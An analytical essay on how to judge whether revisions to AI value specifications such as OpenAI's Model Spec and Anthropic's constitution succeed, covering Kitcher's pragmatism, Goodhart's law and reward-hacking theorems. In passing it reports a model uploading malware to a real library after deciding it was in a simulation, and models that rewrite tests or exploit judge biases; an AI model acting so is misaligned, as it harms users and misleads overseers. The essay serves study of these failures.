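# Measuring whether a moral revision works: proxies for practical success and how they are gamed

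## What it means for a moral revision to work

A value specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave and what it should weigh when considerations conflict. OpenAI publishes one under the name Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its model Claude, and Microsoft added a code of conduct on 14 September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Developers keep changing these texts, which raises the question of how anyone could tell whether a new version is better than the old one. The question is hardest if there are no moral facts to check a text against. In that case, pragmatist philosophers would look at whether the change solves a problem that people have in living together. The available ways to measure this are mostly indirect.

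The revisions can be large. Anthropic's 2023 text was a short set of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). Its January 2026 replacement runs to about 80 pages and consists largely of reasons, because Anthropic hopes that a model that can follow reasons will cope better with unforeseen cases. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the text as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic expects to change the text again, and predicts in *Claude's Constitution* itself that parts of its current thinking will later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". OpenAI issued its first Model Spec in 2024, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the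 usual causes of an update: public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to be recording moral facts. OpenAI writes that its models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Anthropic explains that by good values it does not mean a fixed set of correct ones. A moral realist, someone who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anyone believes, could accept both statements, since people can fail to agree about a truth. Either way, a developer choosing between two drafts has no set of known correct answers to check them against.

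Developers can check fairly directly whether a model follows the text. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios for this purpose and reports that compliance has improved over successive models. But Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution all the time. In one of the cases behind that admission, according to the Harvard Gazette, the model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library.

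A compliance score doesn't measure whether the specification itself is good, and it would also rise if a model got better at following a worse one. OpenAI has three further criteria for the document: people should be able to predict behaviour from it, staff should be able to use it to build tests and diagnose incidents, and it should be open to change without changing constantly. A specification could meet all of these sensible criteria and still make life worse for the people who deal with the model.

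In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited roughly a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, then trained a model on the result. The public text overlapped with Anthropic's own by about 50%. The model trained on it showed lower bias across nine social dimensions than the model trained on Anthropic's text, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri takes this as proof that public drafting is feasible and in some respects gives better outcomes. The bias scores count in the public text's favour, but they cover only one thing that the two texts might affect, and about half the content differed. The experiment leaves open which text people would do better to live under.

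### Progress as solving a problem

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, followed John Dewey in developing a detailed pragmatist account of what it means for a moral revision to work in his book *The Ethical Project* (2011). *Afterthoughts* (Kitcher 2012) restates the main steps in reply to critics.

Kitcher begins with psychological altruism, a disposition to respond to what another individual wants, which he thinks humans share with chimpanzees. It varies in how much weight one gives to others' desires, whose desires get any weight at all, and in which contexts. Our ancestors had enough altruism to live in small groups mixed by age and sex, but not enough to do so easily. They repeatedly failed to respond to one another's desires, which Kitcher calls altruism failures. Desires went unmet, groups threatened to fall apart, and keeping the peace took up a great deal of time. (Amia Srinivasan,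 reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, mentions chimpanzees that spend up to six hours a day huddled together when the group is under stress.) On this account, ethics started at least fifty thousand years ago, when people with language began to agree on rules, punish breaches and tell stories about exemplary conduct.

For Kitcher, then, ethics is a social technology. Its original function is to remedy altruism failures, and it picks up further functions as each solution creates new problems. Ethics progresses when it performs these functions better. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues reject much of Kitcher's argument but endorse this account of progress, which they describe as progress *from* an existing state instead of *to* a fixed endpoint. A revision can therefore be an improvement even if no one knows what a perfect ethics would look like.

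Unlike most philosophers, Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress rather than the reverse. For him, an ethical statement is true if people would adopt it in a progressive change and keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. His main example is the vague rule that telling the truth is good and lying is bad. He expects this rule to last because lies will tend to frustrate somebody's aims as long as people live together and need information from one another.

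By this standard, a moral change is an improvement if it solves or eases a real problem of living together. We can call this pragmatic success. The underlying problem is the condition the change is supposed to remedy, as distinct from the signs by which people notice that condition.

This standard seems usable even if Kitcher is wrong about how norms began. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that norms may have begun as a way of eating together without disgusting one's companions, as a way of avoiding poisons and parasites, or as a by-product of something else. O'Connor and colleagues suspect that their original function was broader than Kitcher allows, something like social coordination in general. Any of these alternatives, if right, would undermine parts of Kitcher's case, including his reply to the moral sceptic. It would leave intact what the reviewer calls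 a simple pragmatism, on which people should reduce altruism failures because so much that they value depends on it. That seems to be enough for judging a value specification, since we can find out whether a model's answers are making a present dispute worse without knowing how norms began.

Conflict between functions is harder to set aside. O'Connor and colleagues accept that "progress from" works well for a single function, or for several that fit together, and argue that it offers no help when one function gains at another's expense. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a small example. It has a norm of warmth and a rule against lying, and OpenAI resolves the clash by ruling out white lies that amount to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. Suppose that a revision makes the model blunter. Users get more accurate answers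 and some of them feel worse treated. Whether the revision worked depends on how much each effect counts. Kitcher grants the general point. No expert, philosophers included, can assign the weights, and individuals can only make proposals to a collective that decides. (He later sets conditions on how such a collective should deliberate.)

### Managing disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply a related pragmatism to AI in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. They take their guiding image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a very large and colourful quilt, rather than to seeing something true and deep more clearly.

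They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which says that rational agents will end up agreeing on a single ethics if they have enough time, information and freedom from bias. They think the axiom needn't be assumed and is probably false, since deep disagreements persist among people who have had plenty of education and time to think. They hold that diverse societies stay together through conventions, norms and institutions that let people deal with one another while continuing to disagree. Legislators from opposing parties, for example, can debate and pass laws without sharing values, as long as they behave as the setting requires. They therefore ask of an AI system, "How can we live together?", and count it as failing when it behaves inappropriately for its context. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from a technical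 support assistant, even if the same model runs both.

This is the appropriateness framework, which has four design principles. A system should have rich information about its context, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, systems should keep adapting through feedback, and several overlapping bodies should have authority over them at once. By this standard, a revised specification works if groups that still disagree can manage their conflicts better under it. Unlike Kitcher, who sees a lack of responsiveness as a cause that needs treating, Leibo and colleagues require only that institutions cope with the conflicts, not that people become more responsive to one another.

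They acknowledge that stability can have several sources. It can come from perceived legitimacy, as when the losing side accepts a judge's ruling because it regards the process as valid. It can also come from coercion, inertia, or the self-interest of powerful groups that profit from an arrangement, and people may behave as if they agreed with a rule while privately rejecting it. The example they give of coercion is the federal enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, an apt one because force supported a change that relieved people of a serious problem. So neither coercion nor calm is enough to show whether a revision has succeeded.

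Leibo and colleagues write that living together goes beyond "a stable state of peace with minimal conflict" and includes the conditions under which a society can grow, adapt and innovate. They call this collective flourishing, and it is much harder to measure than conflict.

### Symptom and disease

The philosopher Allen Buchanan accused Kitcher of wavering between two accounts of what ethics is for, an objection that matters a lot for measurement. On one account, the ultimate function of ethics is to avoid the social costs of altruism failures, and remedying the failures matters only so far as it helps do that. On the other, the function is to remedy the failures themselves, whether or not this is the best way to avoid the costs.

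The two accounts can recommend different things. Suppose a few strong families in a village ignore the wishes of the weaker ones, who retaliate by stealing livestock. The strong families could start taking the others' wishes into account, or they could hire guards. If the function of ethics is to avoid social costs, hiring guards may work just as well and cost less.

Buchanan had another objection to the second account. He read Kitcher as committed to a kind of altruism in which each person gives equal weight to everyone's desires. That is already a moral ideal, so building it into the definition of the problem assumes the conclusion.

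Kitcher answers with a medical analogy. Social tension and the frustrations people feel are symptoms, and the disease is the widespread tendency not to respond to others, which arises because human altruism is so limited. As with many parasitic infections, the treatment has to reach the source. To the charge that his account has an ideal built in, he replies that he does not prescribe any particular form of altruism in advance. Giving everyone equal weight is one possibility among a great many, and people had to negotiate which kind of responsiveness their situation called for. He adds the empirical claim that a small band whose members all needed one another could not solve the problem without attending to every member's wishes.

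The reply seems adequate as an account of what Kitcher meant, but the empirical claim that unresponsive societies will be tense is shakier. It is plausible for a band of eighty people, in which one slighted hunter could do real damage. In a large society, a majority may hardly need a given minority, and quieting the minority can then be easier than listening to it. Kitcher himself thinks that hierarchy came with larger societies and distorted the whole project. He also argues that because people's actions now affect one another across the world, responsiveness has to widen. But that is a proposal about what people should do, and it does not support the empirical claim.

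In the London Review of Books, Srinivasan also asks what Kitcher could say to someone who offered to ease social tension through genocide or fascism. He has no obvious reply if the function of ethics is to reduce tension. But if its function is to remedy failures of responsiveness, he can reply that persecution is about as complete a failure to respond to others as there could be, so it cannot be the remedy, however calm society becomes afterwards. Srinivasan herself thinks his defence lies in his method of mutual deliberation, and she doubts that it holds, since fear and false consciousness can easily produce consensus on bad ideas. Still, the distinction between social tension and the underlying failures of responsiveness matters, because without it any regime that kept its population calm would count as a pragmatic success.

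Distinguishing a problem from its symptoms makes success harder to measure, because the problem itself is mostly hidden. Someone who wants to know whether a revision worked can count quarrels, complaints, favourable survey answers, or years without a revolt, but these only show whether there are symptoms. Symptoms can subside because the problem was solved or because they were suppressed, just as a fever can fall because the infection cleared or because the patient took aspirin.

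In an invented case, a developer's model moderates a town's online forum. It removes a religious minority's posts about their own customs as offensive but leaves up posts mocking those customs. The developer rewrites the passage on offensive speech. Six months later, appeals against removals have fallen by half, there are fewer quarrels, most members say in a survey that they approve of the moderation, and nobody is asking for another change. The developer would see these results if the revision had worked, but also if most of the minority had given up and left the forum. The developer cannot tell from these four measures which happened, so somebody would have to look for the people who left. This problem arises even though nobody has tried to game the measures. Once people or systems gain from moving a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it stood for, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

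### Whether "function" hides a norm

A second line of criticism concerns the notion of "function." Chrys Mantzavinos, one of Kitcher's commentators, called it "crypto-normative" because anyone who counts a change as progress for serving the function of ethics must already think that serving this function is good. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly expects Kitcher's readers to keep asking whether fulfilling the natural function of ethics is good.

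Kitcher replies that functions come from problems. A problem is subjective in that a situation frustrates the desires of the people in it, and objective in that the situation would frustrate almost anyone in their place, whatever they wanted. For example, almost anyone would be frustrated in a society where nobody can rely on anybody. He concedes that "almost anyone" brings in an idea of the normal human being, which a critic may call normative, but what matters to him is that people can apply the idea by ordinary observation. Nobody finds it mysterious that scientists can establish that normal human beings have 23 pairs of chromosomes, even though some people have a different number.

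O'Connor and colleagues make the older form of the charge, which goes back to David Hume. They say Kitcher has tried and failed to get an "ought" out of an "is". Kitcher replies that people start with beliefs and commitments they already have, learn something new, and ask how to change them, rather than trying to deduce a morality from bare facts. This describes the revision of a value specification rather well, because the developer already has a text with commitments in it and a report that something is going wrong.

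Kitcher's test works best on gross problems and is less decisive for the sort of passage that developers edit. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and it violates the Model Spec if it insists that the user first justify the venture ethically. An unrequested lecture would annoy nearly anyone who had asked for a business plan, so there is a problem here in Kitcher's sense. But somebody who has lost a parent to lung cancer may see the problem in how easily the company gets its plan. Observation can establish that both problems exist, but not which one the passage ought to address. Choosing between them requires a norm, and it seems better to admit this than to argue about whether "function" is a neutral word. Pragmatic success is always success at solving a stated problem, so whoever claims it should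 say whose problem it was.

### Four proxies

Nobody can observe pragmatic success directly, so people judge a revision using proxies, measurable signals that stand in for it. Each of the four main proxies has some merit from a pragmatist's point of view.

- Endorsement is the share of the people affected who say that they approve of a change. Pragmatists recognise no authority above the people concerned, and Kitcher says of his own proposals that they cannot be fully justified until others have considered and endorsed them.
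- Reduced conflict is a fall in the number or severity of disputes. For Leibo and colleagues, managing conflict is a large part of what norms and institutions are for.
- Complaint rates are the number of grievances that people lodge through a given channel over a given period. A complaint is a first-hand report of a problem, and Kitcher, following Dewey, credits much of past moral progress to excluded people whose voices became "too loud to ignore".
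- Stability is the length of time for which an arrangement lasts without breaking down or being reversed. A solution that works should last, and Kitcher builds survival into his definition of moral truth, although for him only survival through further *progressive* changes counts.

The evidence from AI systems covers these four very unevenly. It is richest for endorsement, because developers build and revise their models by asking people what they think. They collect ratings of answers, run surveys and invite comments on drafts, which produces data that other researchers can examine.

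The other three are harder to measure. Value specifications are only a few years old and developers rewrite them often, so hardly any version has been in place long enough to show whether it is stable. OpenAI usually writes its specification to stay no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. Effects on conflict are hard to isolate because the model and the text tend to change together, and the people involved have many other reasons to quarrel. A complaint rate means little unless someone outside the complaint channel finds out how many aggrieved people never used it.

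Governments, police forces and petition offices have long counted complaints and disturbances, and historians and social scientists have compared the official figures with what people were living through. Most of the evidence on complaint rates, reduced conflict and stability therefore comes from human institutions, where officials collect these signals and citizens produce them. An AI developer who relied on the same signals could plausibly run into the same problems, but that is an inference from human institutions, not an observation of an AI system.

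## How a signal comes apart from the problem it stands for

Goodhart's law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. He warned that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits that version to Keith Hoskin and says Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

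The social psychologist Donald Campbell gave a similar warning, now known as Campbell's law. He thought that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about social processes goes further than Goodhart did. Suppose the staff of an online forum earn a bonus when complaints fall. Goodhart's law predicts that the complaint count will become a poor guide to how well they run the forum, and Campbell's law adds that the complaints procedure will get worse at helping the people who use it.

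*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause such failures and often occur together. The examples here are invented.

- **Regressional:** anyone who selects the highest scores selects good luck along with merit. A developer who surveys people about forty drafts and adopts the most popular one will usually find that it does less well in the next survey.
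- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Among forums with twenty to sixty complaints a month, the quieter ones may well be better run, but a forum with no complaints at all may have a broken complaint form.
- **Causal:** two things go together, but changing one leaves the other as it was. Well-run forums get few complaints, so a manager limits each member to one complaint a year, and the forum runs no better than before.
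- **Adversarial:** somebody with different aims acts on the measure. Moderators who earn a bonus for low complaint numbers talk members out of complaining.

Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid the regressional kind, since any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the top scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat. Both seem right, because people can allow for the gap even though they can't remove it. If merit and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a draft that scores ten points above average will, on average, be only five points above average in merit, so a developer who knows this can halve the apparent gain. The extremal kind has no similar correction, because data from the ordinary range don't show where the score stops tracking merit.

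The adversarial kind depends on how capable the other party is. Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that the language models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure actively, and advises caution in applying its results to stronger ones. A later survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), includes models that rewrite tests or exploit the biases of whatever judge scores them.

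### A model of complaints

A very simple model shows how a complaint count can fall while the underlying problem stays:

counted complaints = grievances × reporting rate × share recorded

The reporting rate is the share of people with a grievance who voice it through the channel that officials count. The share recorded is the proportion of those complaints that enter the figures. If 1,000 people each have one grievance, half complain, and staff record 90% of the complaints, the count is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 450.

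Suppose a manager has to bring the number of complaints down to 270. She could resolve 400 of the grievances. She could also make complaining harder, with a longer form behind a login, until only 30% of people with a grievance complain. Or she could have staff reclassify many complaints as "feedback", which doesn't count. The costs in this table are invented.

| Route | Grievances | Reporting rate | Share recorded | Counted complaints | Cost |
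|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 450 | $0 |
| Solve 400 grievances | 600 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 270 | $20,000 |
| Discourage complaints | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 270 | $5,000 |
| Reclassify complaints | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 270 | $2,000 |

A manager who cares only about the number of complaints will reclassify them. If auditors check the records and rule that out, she will discourage people from complaining. This is suppression, which lowers a signal of trouble by making the trouble harder or riskier to report. Solving the grievances would also lower the number, but it is the hardest of the three methods.

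Somebody who wants her to solve grievances could fine her for suppressing complaints. The fine has to exceed the $15,000 that suppression saves her, or $75 for each of the 200 complaints that people no longer make. If an inspector catches only one case in ten, the fine has to exceed $150,000. Reclassifying needs its own fine of more than $18,000, or she will switch to that. All these fines require an inspector who can find out how many people had a grievance and kept quiet.

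The number of complaints is the number of grievances times the reporting rate, so a manager who suppresses reporting then has less reason to solve people's grievances. At a reporting rate of 0.5, the manager has to solve two grievances, at $50 each, to prevent one complaint, which costs $100. At a rate of 0.3, preventing one complaint this way costs about $167.

The count can also understate her success. Suppose she solves 400 grievances and also makes complaining so easy that the reporting rate rises to 0.8. The count is then 600 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 432, a fall of only 4%. Anyone who judged her by the count would conclude that she had achieved almost nothing.

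A team that tries several designs for the complaint page and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints could easily end up with the most discouraging form, even if nobody meant to silence people. The risk comes from optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and how widely someone searches for ways to improve the score. A wider search is more likely to come across ways of suppressing complaints if suppression is easy.

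### Who complains

The reporting rate of 0.5 was an assumption. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), by the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, describes three steps that lead to a complaint. A person has to recognise that she has been injured (naming), hold somebody else responsible (blaming), and ask that party for a remedy (claiming). People can drop out at every step. In one of the paper's examples, some people living downwind of a nuclear test site have cancer because of the tests and don't know that they are ill. Someone who does know may never connect the illness with the tests.

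Richard Miller and Sarat measured the later steps in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980–81), using a survey of about 5,000 American households. Out of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim. Of those claims, 449 became what Miller and Sarat call disputes, meaning the other side rejected all or part of the claim. Only 103 of the grievances reached a lawyer and 50 reached a court.

The figures for discrimination were much lower. Out of 1,000 grievances, 294 led to a claim, 216 became disputes, 29 reached a lawyer and 8 reached a court. So most people who believed they had suffered discrimination never raised it with whoever was responsible. When people did, the other side rejected about 73% of their claims at least in part, compared with 63% of claims in general. Some of those who kept quiet may have expected a refusal.

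This unevenness matters for anyone who uses the number of complaints to decide which problems to solve. At the rates Miller and Sarat found, solving 100 general grievances would remove about 72 claims, while solving 100 discrimination grievances would remove about 29. If each grievance takes the same effort to solve, a manager who wants fewer claims should leave discrimination until last. She would then be neglecting the people who were already least likely to speak up, even though she hadn't suppressed anyone's complaints.

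The survey is old and covers problems such as disputes with landlords, employers and sellers, so its figures can't be used directly to estimate the share of chatbot users who report a bad answer. But they make it hard to assume that people who don't complain are satisfied. The figures also leave out people who were harmed but didn't recognize it.

### Changing what people want

There are, then, at least four ways to move a signal. One can fix the problem, change who speaks, change what is recorded, or change what people want. They apply to endorsement as well as to complaints. A developer whose specification has poor approval ratings could remove what people dislike. It could also survey only contented users, or count "no opinion" as approval. And people's approval might rise because they had come to expect less. (Fear adds a further complication, since people may publicly approve of what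 they privately reject, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification.)

In the model, changing wants lowers the number of grievances itself. If 400 people stop minding how a forum treats them, grievances fall from 1,000 to 600 and the count falls to 270, just as if someone had solved their problem. Even a perfect confidential survey of grievances would show this drop. Changed wants are therefore harder to detect than suppression, which leaves grievances that a patient interviewer could find.

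The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk in this way to fit what a person believes is available. Elster distinguishes it from a preference that comes from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the city will probably still prefer it whichever she can have, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if they came within reach.

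The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. An official who allocated doctors by these answers would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

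Adaptive preferences are a difficulty for pragmatists because, if a problem consists in a frustrated desire, it seems to disappear when the desire does. Kitcher's two tests for a problem can then give different results. A sick widow who has stopped hoping for better health may not feel frustrated, but almost anyone else in her place would. It seems right to go by how others would feel in such cases, because otherwise lowering people's expectations would be as good as helping them.

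Not every change in what people want is suspect, though. Members of a forum may object to a rule against posting other people's addresses until they learn that a stranger followed someone home. Their objections then disappear because they know more. Elster's contrast suggests that we can tell whether a change is suspect by asking whether people would want the old option back if they could have it. A model that kept telling users that nothing could be done about their complaints might teach them to stop minding, but this is a possibility, not a finding about any existing system.

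### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The argument so far has rested on examples. Several mathematical results address the general case, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy instead of the true goal. They call the pair hackable if the proxy and the goal rank any two available behaviours, or policies, in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher on the request than another is at least as good for the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone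 scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

Their discouraging main theorem applies when the available policies include a continuous range, so that the system can adjust the probabilities of its actions by any small amount. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the goal does, or if either one treats them all as equal. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that add up over time.

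Suppose a system can choose between whole policies by lottery, and the proxy and the goal agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Suppose also that another policy, B, lies 80% of the way from worst to best on the proxy but only 40% on the goal. A lottery that gives the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise lies 60% of the way up on both scales, so it is worse than B on the proxy but better on the goal. Such a lottery exists whenever the two scales place B differently.

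When the list of policies is finite, a non-trivial proxy can differ from the goal and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often each one visits each state and takes each action. The original claim fails for just two policies. If the goal ranks A above B, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the goal, or reverses the order, which makes it hackable.

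A developer choosing among a dozen drafts is closer to the finite case, while training a model on a reward signal is closer to the continuous one. But the finite result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which is no reason to think that complaint counts or approval ratings are suitable.

The definition is also very strict. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find that pair, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that are correlated with the goal under some reference policy, and counts such a proxy as hackable if fully optimising it produces a worse result than the reference policy did. This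 seems closer to what matters when a developer revises a specification. If the reference policy is the model's behaviour under the old text, a correlated proxy is hackable when fully optimising it would leave people worse off than before the revision.

### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that covers only some of the things people care about. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the proxy. Because all four compete for limited attention and space, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

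Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The designer's total is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the total is about 14.1, less than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

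Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions this happens with every incomplete proxy, and that the eventual loss has no limit. The conditions are that people always prefer more of each attribute, that the attributes compete for resources, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. In the numerical example the loss is modest because the omitted attribute, well-being, can't fall below zero. In the forum case from the previous section, the omitted attribute might be whether the religious minority can take part at all, and that can fall until they have all left.

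According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Sven Neth objected that this covers only proxies that leave something out. A simpler proxy might include everything people care about and still get it slightly wrong. Cross and colleagues examine that case and find that the danger remains. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant and has the same two goals as its owners, serving many meals and satisfying customers. If it gives the number of meals too much weight, it may serve as many as possible to customers who hate them. A survey could fail in the same way if it asked about every relevant concern but added up the answers with the wrong weights.

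In another of their models, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with its owners about three of the four possible settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Testing it on settings chosen at random would show 75% agreement. With more switches, the system could score far higher and still disagree with its owners about a single fatal setting.

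Cross and colleagues are clear that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. The railway example needs a system that is right about everything except the worst outcome, which it ranks first, and this is logically possible but rather contrived. The restaurant example seems more worrying because the mistake is so ordinary.

### Where over-optimisation begins

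Other work models a measured score as an option's true merit plus an error, and studies how merit changes as the required score rises. The result depends largely on the "tails" of the distributions of merit and error, meaning how common extreme values are. Wealth has a heavy tail, while height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that Goodhart's law is very weak if the errors in a score follow a bell curve, but strong if they have a heavy tail of a certain kind, thicker than that of merit. In the second case, options reach the top mostly through enormous errors, so among the top scores, a higher score goes with less merit.

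Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that work's assumption that the size of the error is unrelated to merit. When merit and error both follow bell curves and merit varies more, they find what they call a benign Goodhart effect: the correlation between score and merit fades among the highest scores, but merit keeps rising. If merit and error are independent and merit has three times the variance, raising the required score by one point raises average merit by about three quarters of a point.

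They also construct a case in which errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest where merit is lowest. Expected merit then falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. A lighter tail makes it fall faster here. Doubling a high required score cuts expected merit to about a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to about an eighth with a somewhat lighter tail. So how error relates to merit can matter as much as how heavy the tails are.

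Complaint counts could plausibly have this kind of connection. If people are most afraid to complain where they are treated worst, the count will be most misleading there. Rewarding the managers with the fewest complaints would then mean rewarding some of the worst managers. Whether real complaint counts behave this way is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal in mathematical form, nobody can work out the tails of the error, and so nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They think the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, and that developers need to limit optimisation. Their argument about prediction seems right, but it is much less certain that harm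 is the default. That claim rests on the idea that errors can grow in the many directions a proxy leaves unconstrained, which is reasonable, but the theorems don't establish it. People may also be able to notice that they have passed the turning point, even if they can't predict it.

### Weak pressure

Most of these results concern what could happen, or what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely. They don't show that a little optimisation of an imperfect proxy does harm, and it often helps. Wang and colleagues report that when language models are trained, a higher reward usually goes with better answers early on, but this connection fails under strong optimisation. In the recommendation example, the designer gains a quarter of the original value before anything goes wrong.

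A developer who compares two drafts once a year, and looks at complaints among other things, selects only weakly for a low complaint count. If nobody's pay depends on the result and nobody has changed the complaint form, a large fall in complaints is decent evidence that something has improved. The same fall would be much weaker evidence if a team had spent the year testing hundreds of changes against the complaint count.

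Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which any sufficiently small step that raises the proxy also raises the total. The proxy has to contain the attributes that people care about most in the present situation, allowing for the resources needed to increase each one, and the system must not waste resources. After each step the designer has to choose the attributes again, because people's priorities change as some needs are met and others are neglected. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being start out plentiful, so it makes sense to begin with revenue and engagement. Once all four are equal, going further in the same direction does harm. The proxy keeps rising even then, so the designer needs some other way to find out what people are now short of.

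## Surveyed endorsement and the revision of OpenAI's Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave, and then revised the Model Spec partly in response. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the method and discusses its weaknesses fairly openly. The survey put much less optimization pressure on endorsement than the ratings users click inside a product, because the answers passed through researchers and reviewers before affecting the text.

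### What OpenAI asked

The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. Each saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. In one prompt, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published this prompt with the rest of the data in *CoVal*.

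For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their choices. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about how best to answer and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o.

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and told it to rank the same four responses according to the text. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec Ranker. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

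If the 80% refers to which of two responses is better, guessing would give 50%, so the result is well above chance. But an average like this depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that three quarters of the prompts concern matters like honesty, with 90% agreement, and the rest concern contested subjects, with 50%. The average is then 80%. If contested subjects made up only an eighth of the prompts, the average would be 85%, with the same text and the same people. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts where the right answer is subjective, which probably lowered its figure.)

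### What changed

OpenAI divided the proposals from the survey into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal was a clarification if participants wanted something that the Model Spec's principles already supported but its wording left unclear. OpenAI also said it would be less willing to change passages that had more authority over users and developers.

The best-documented change clarifies the rule on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies to content about any politician, party or campaign. LLMBase's *OpenAI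 Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same change.

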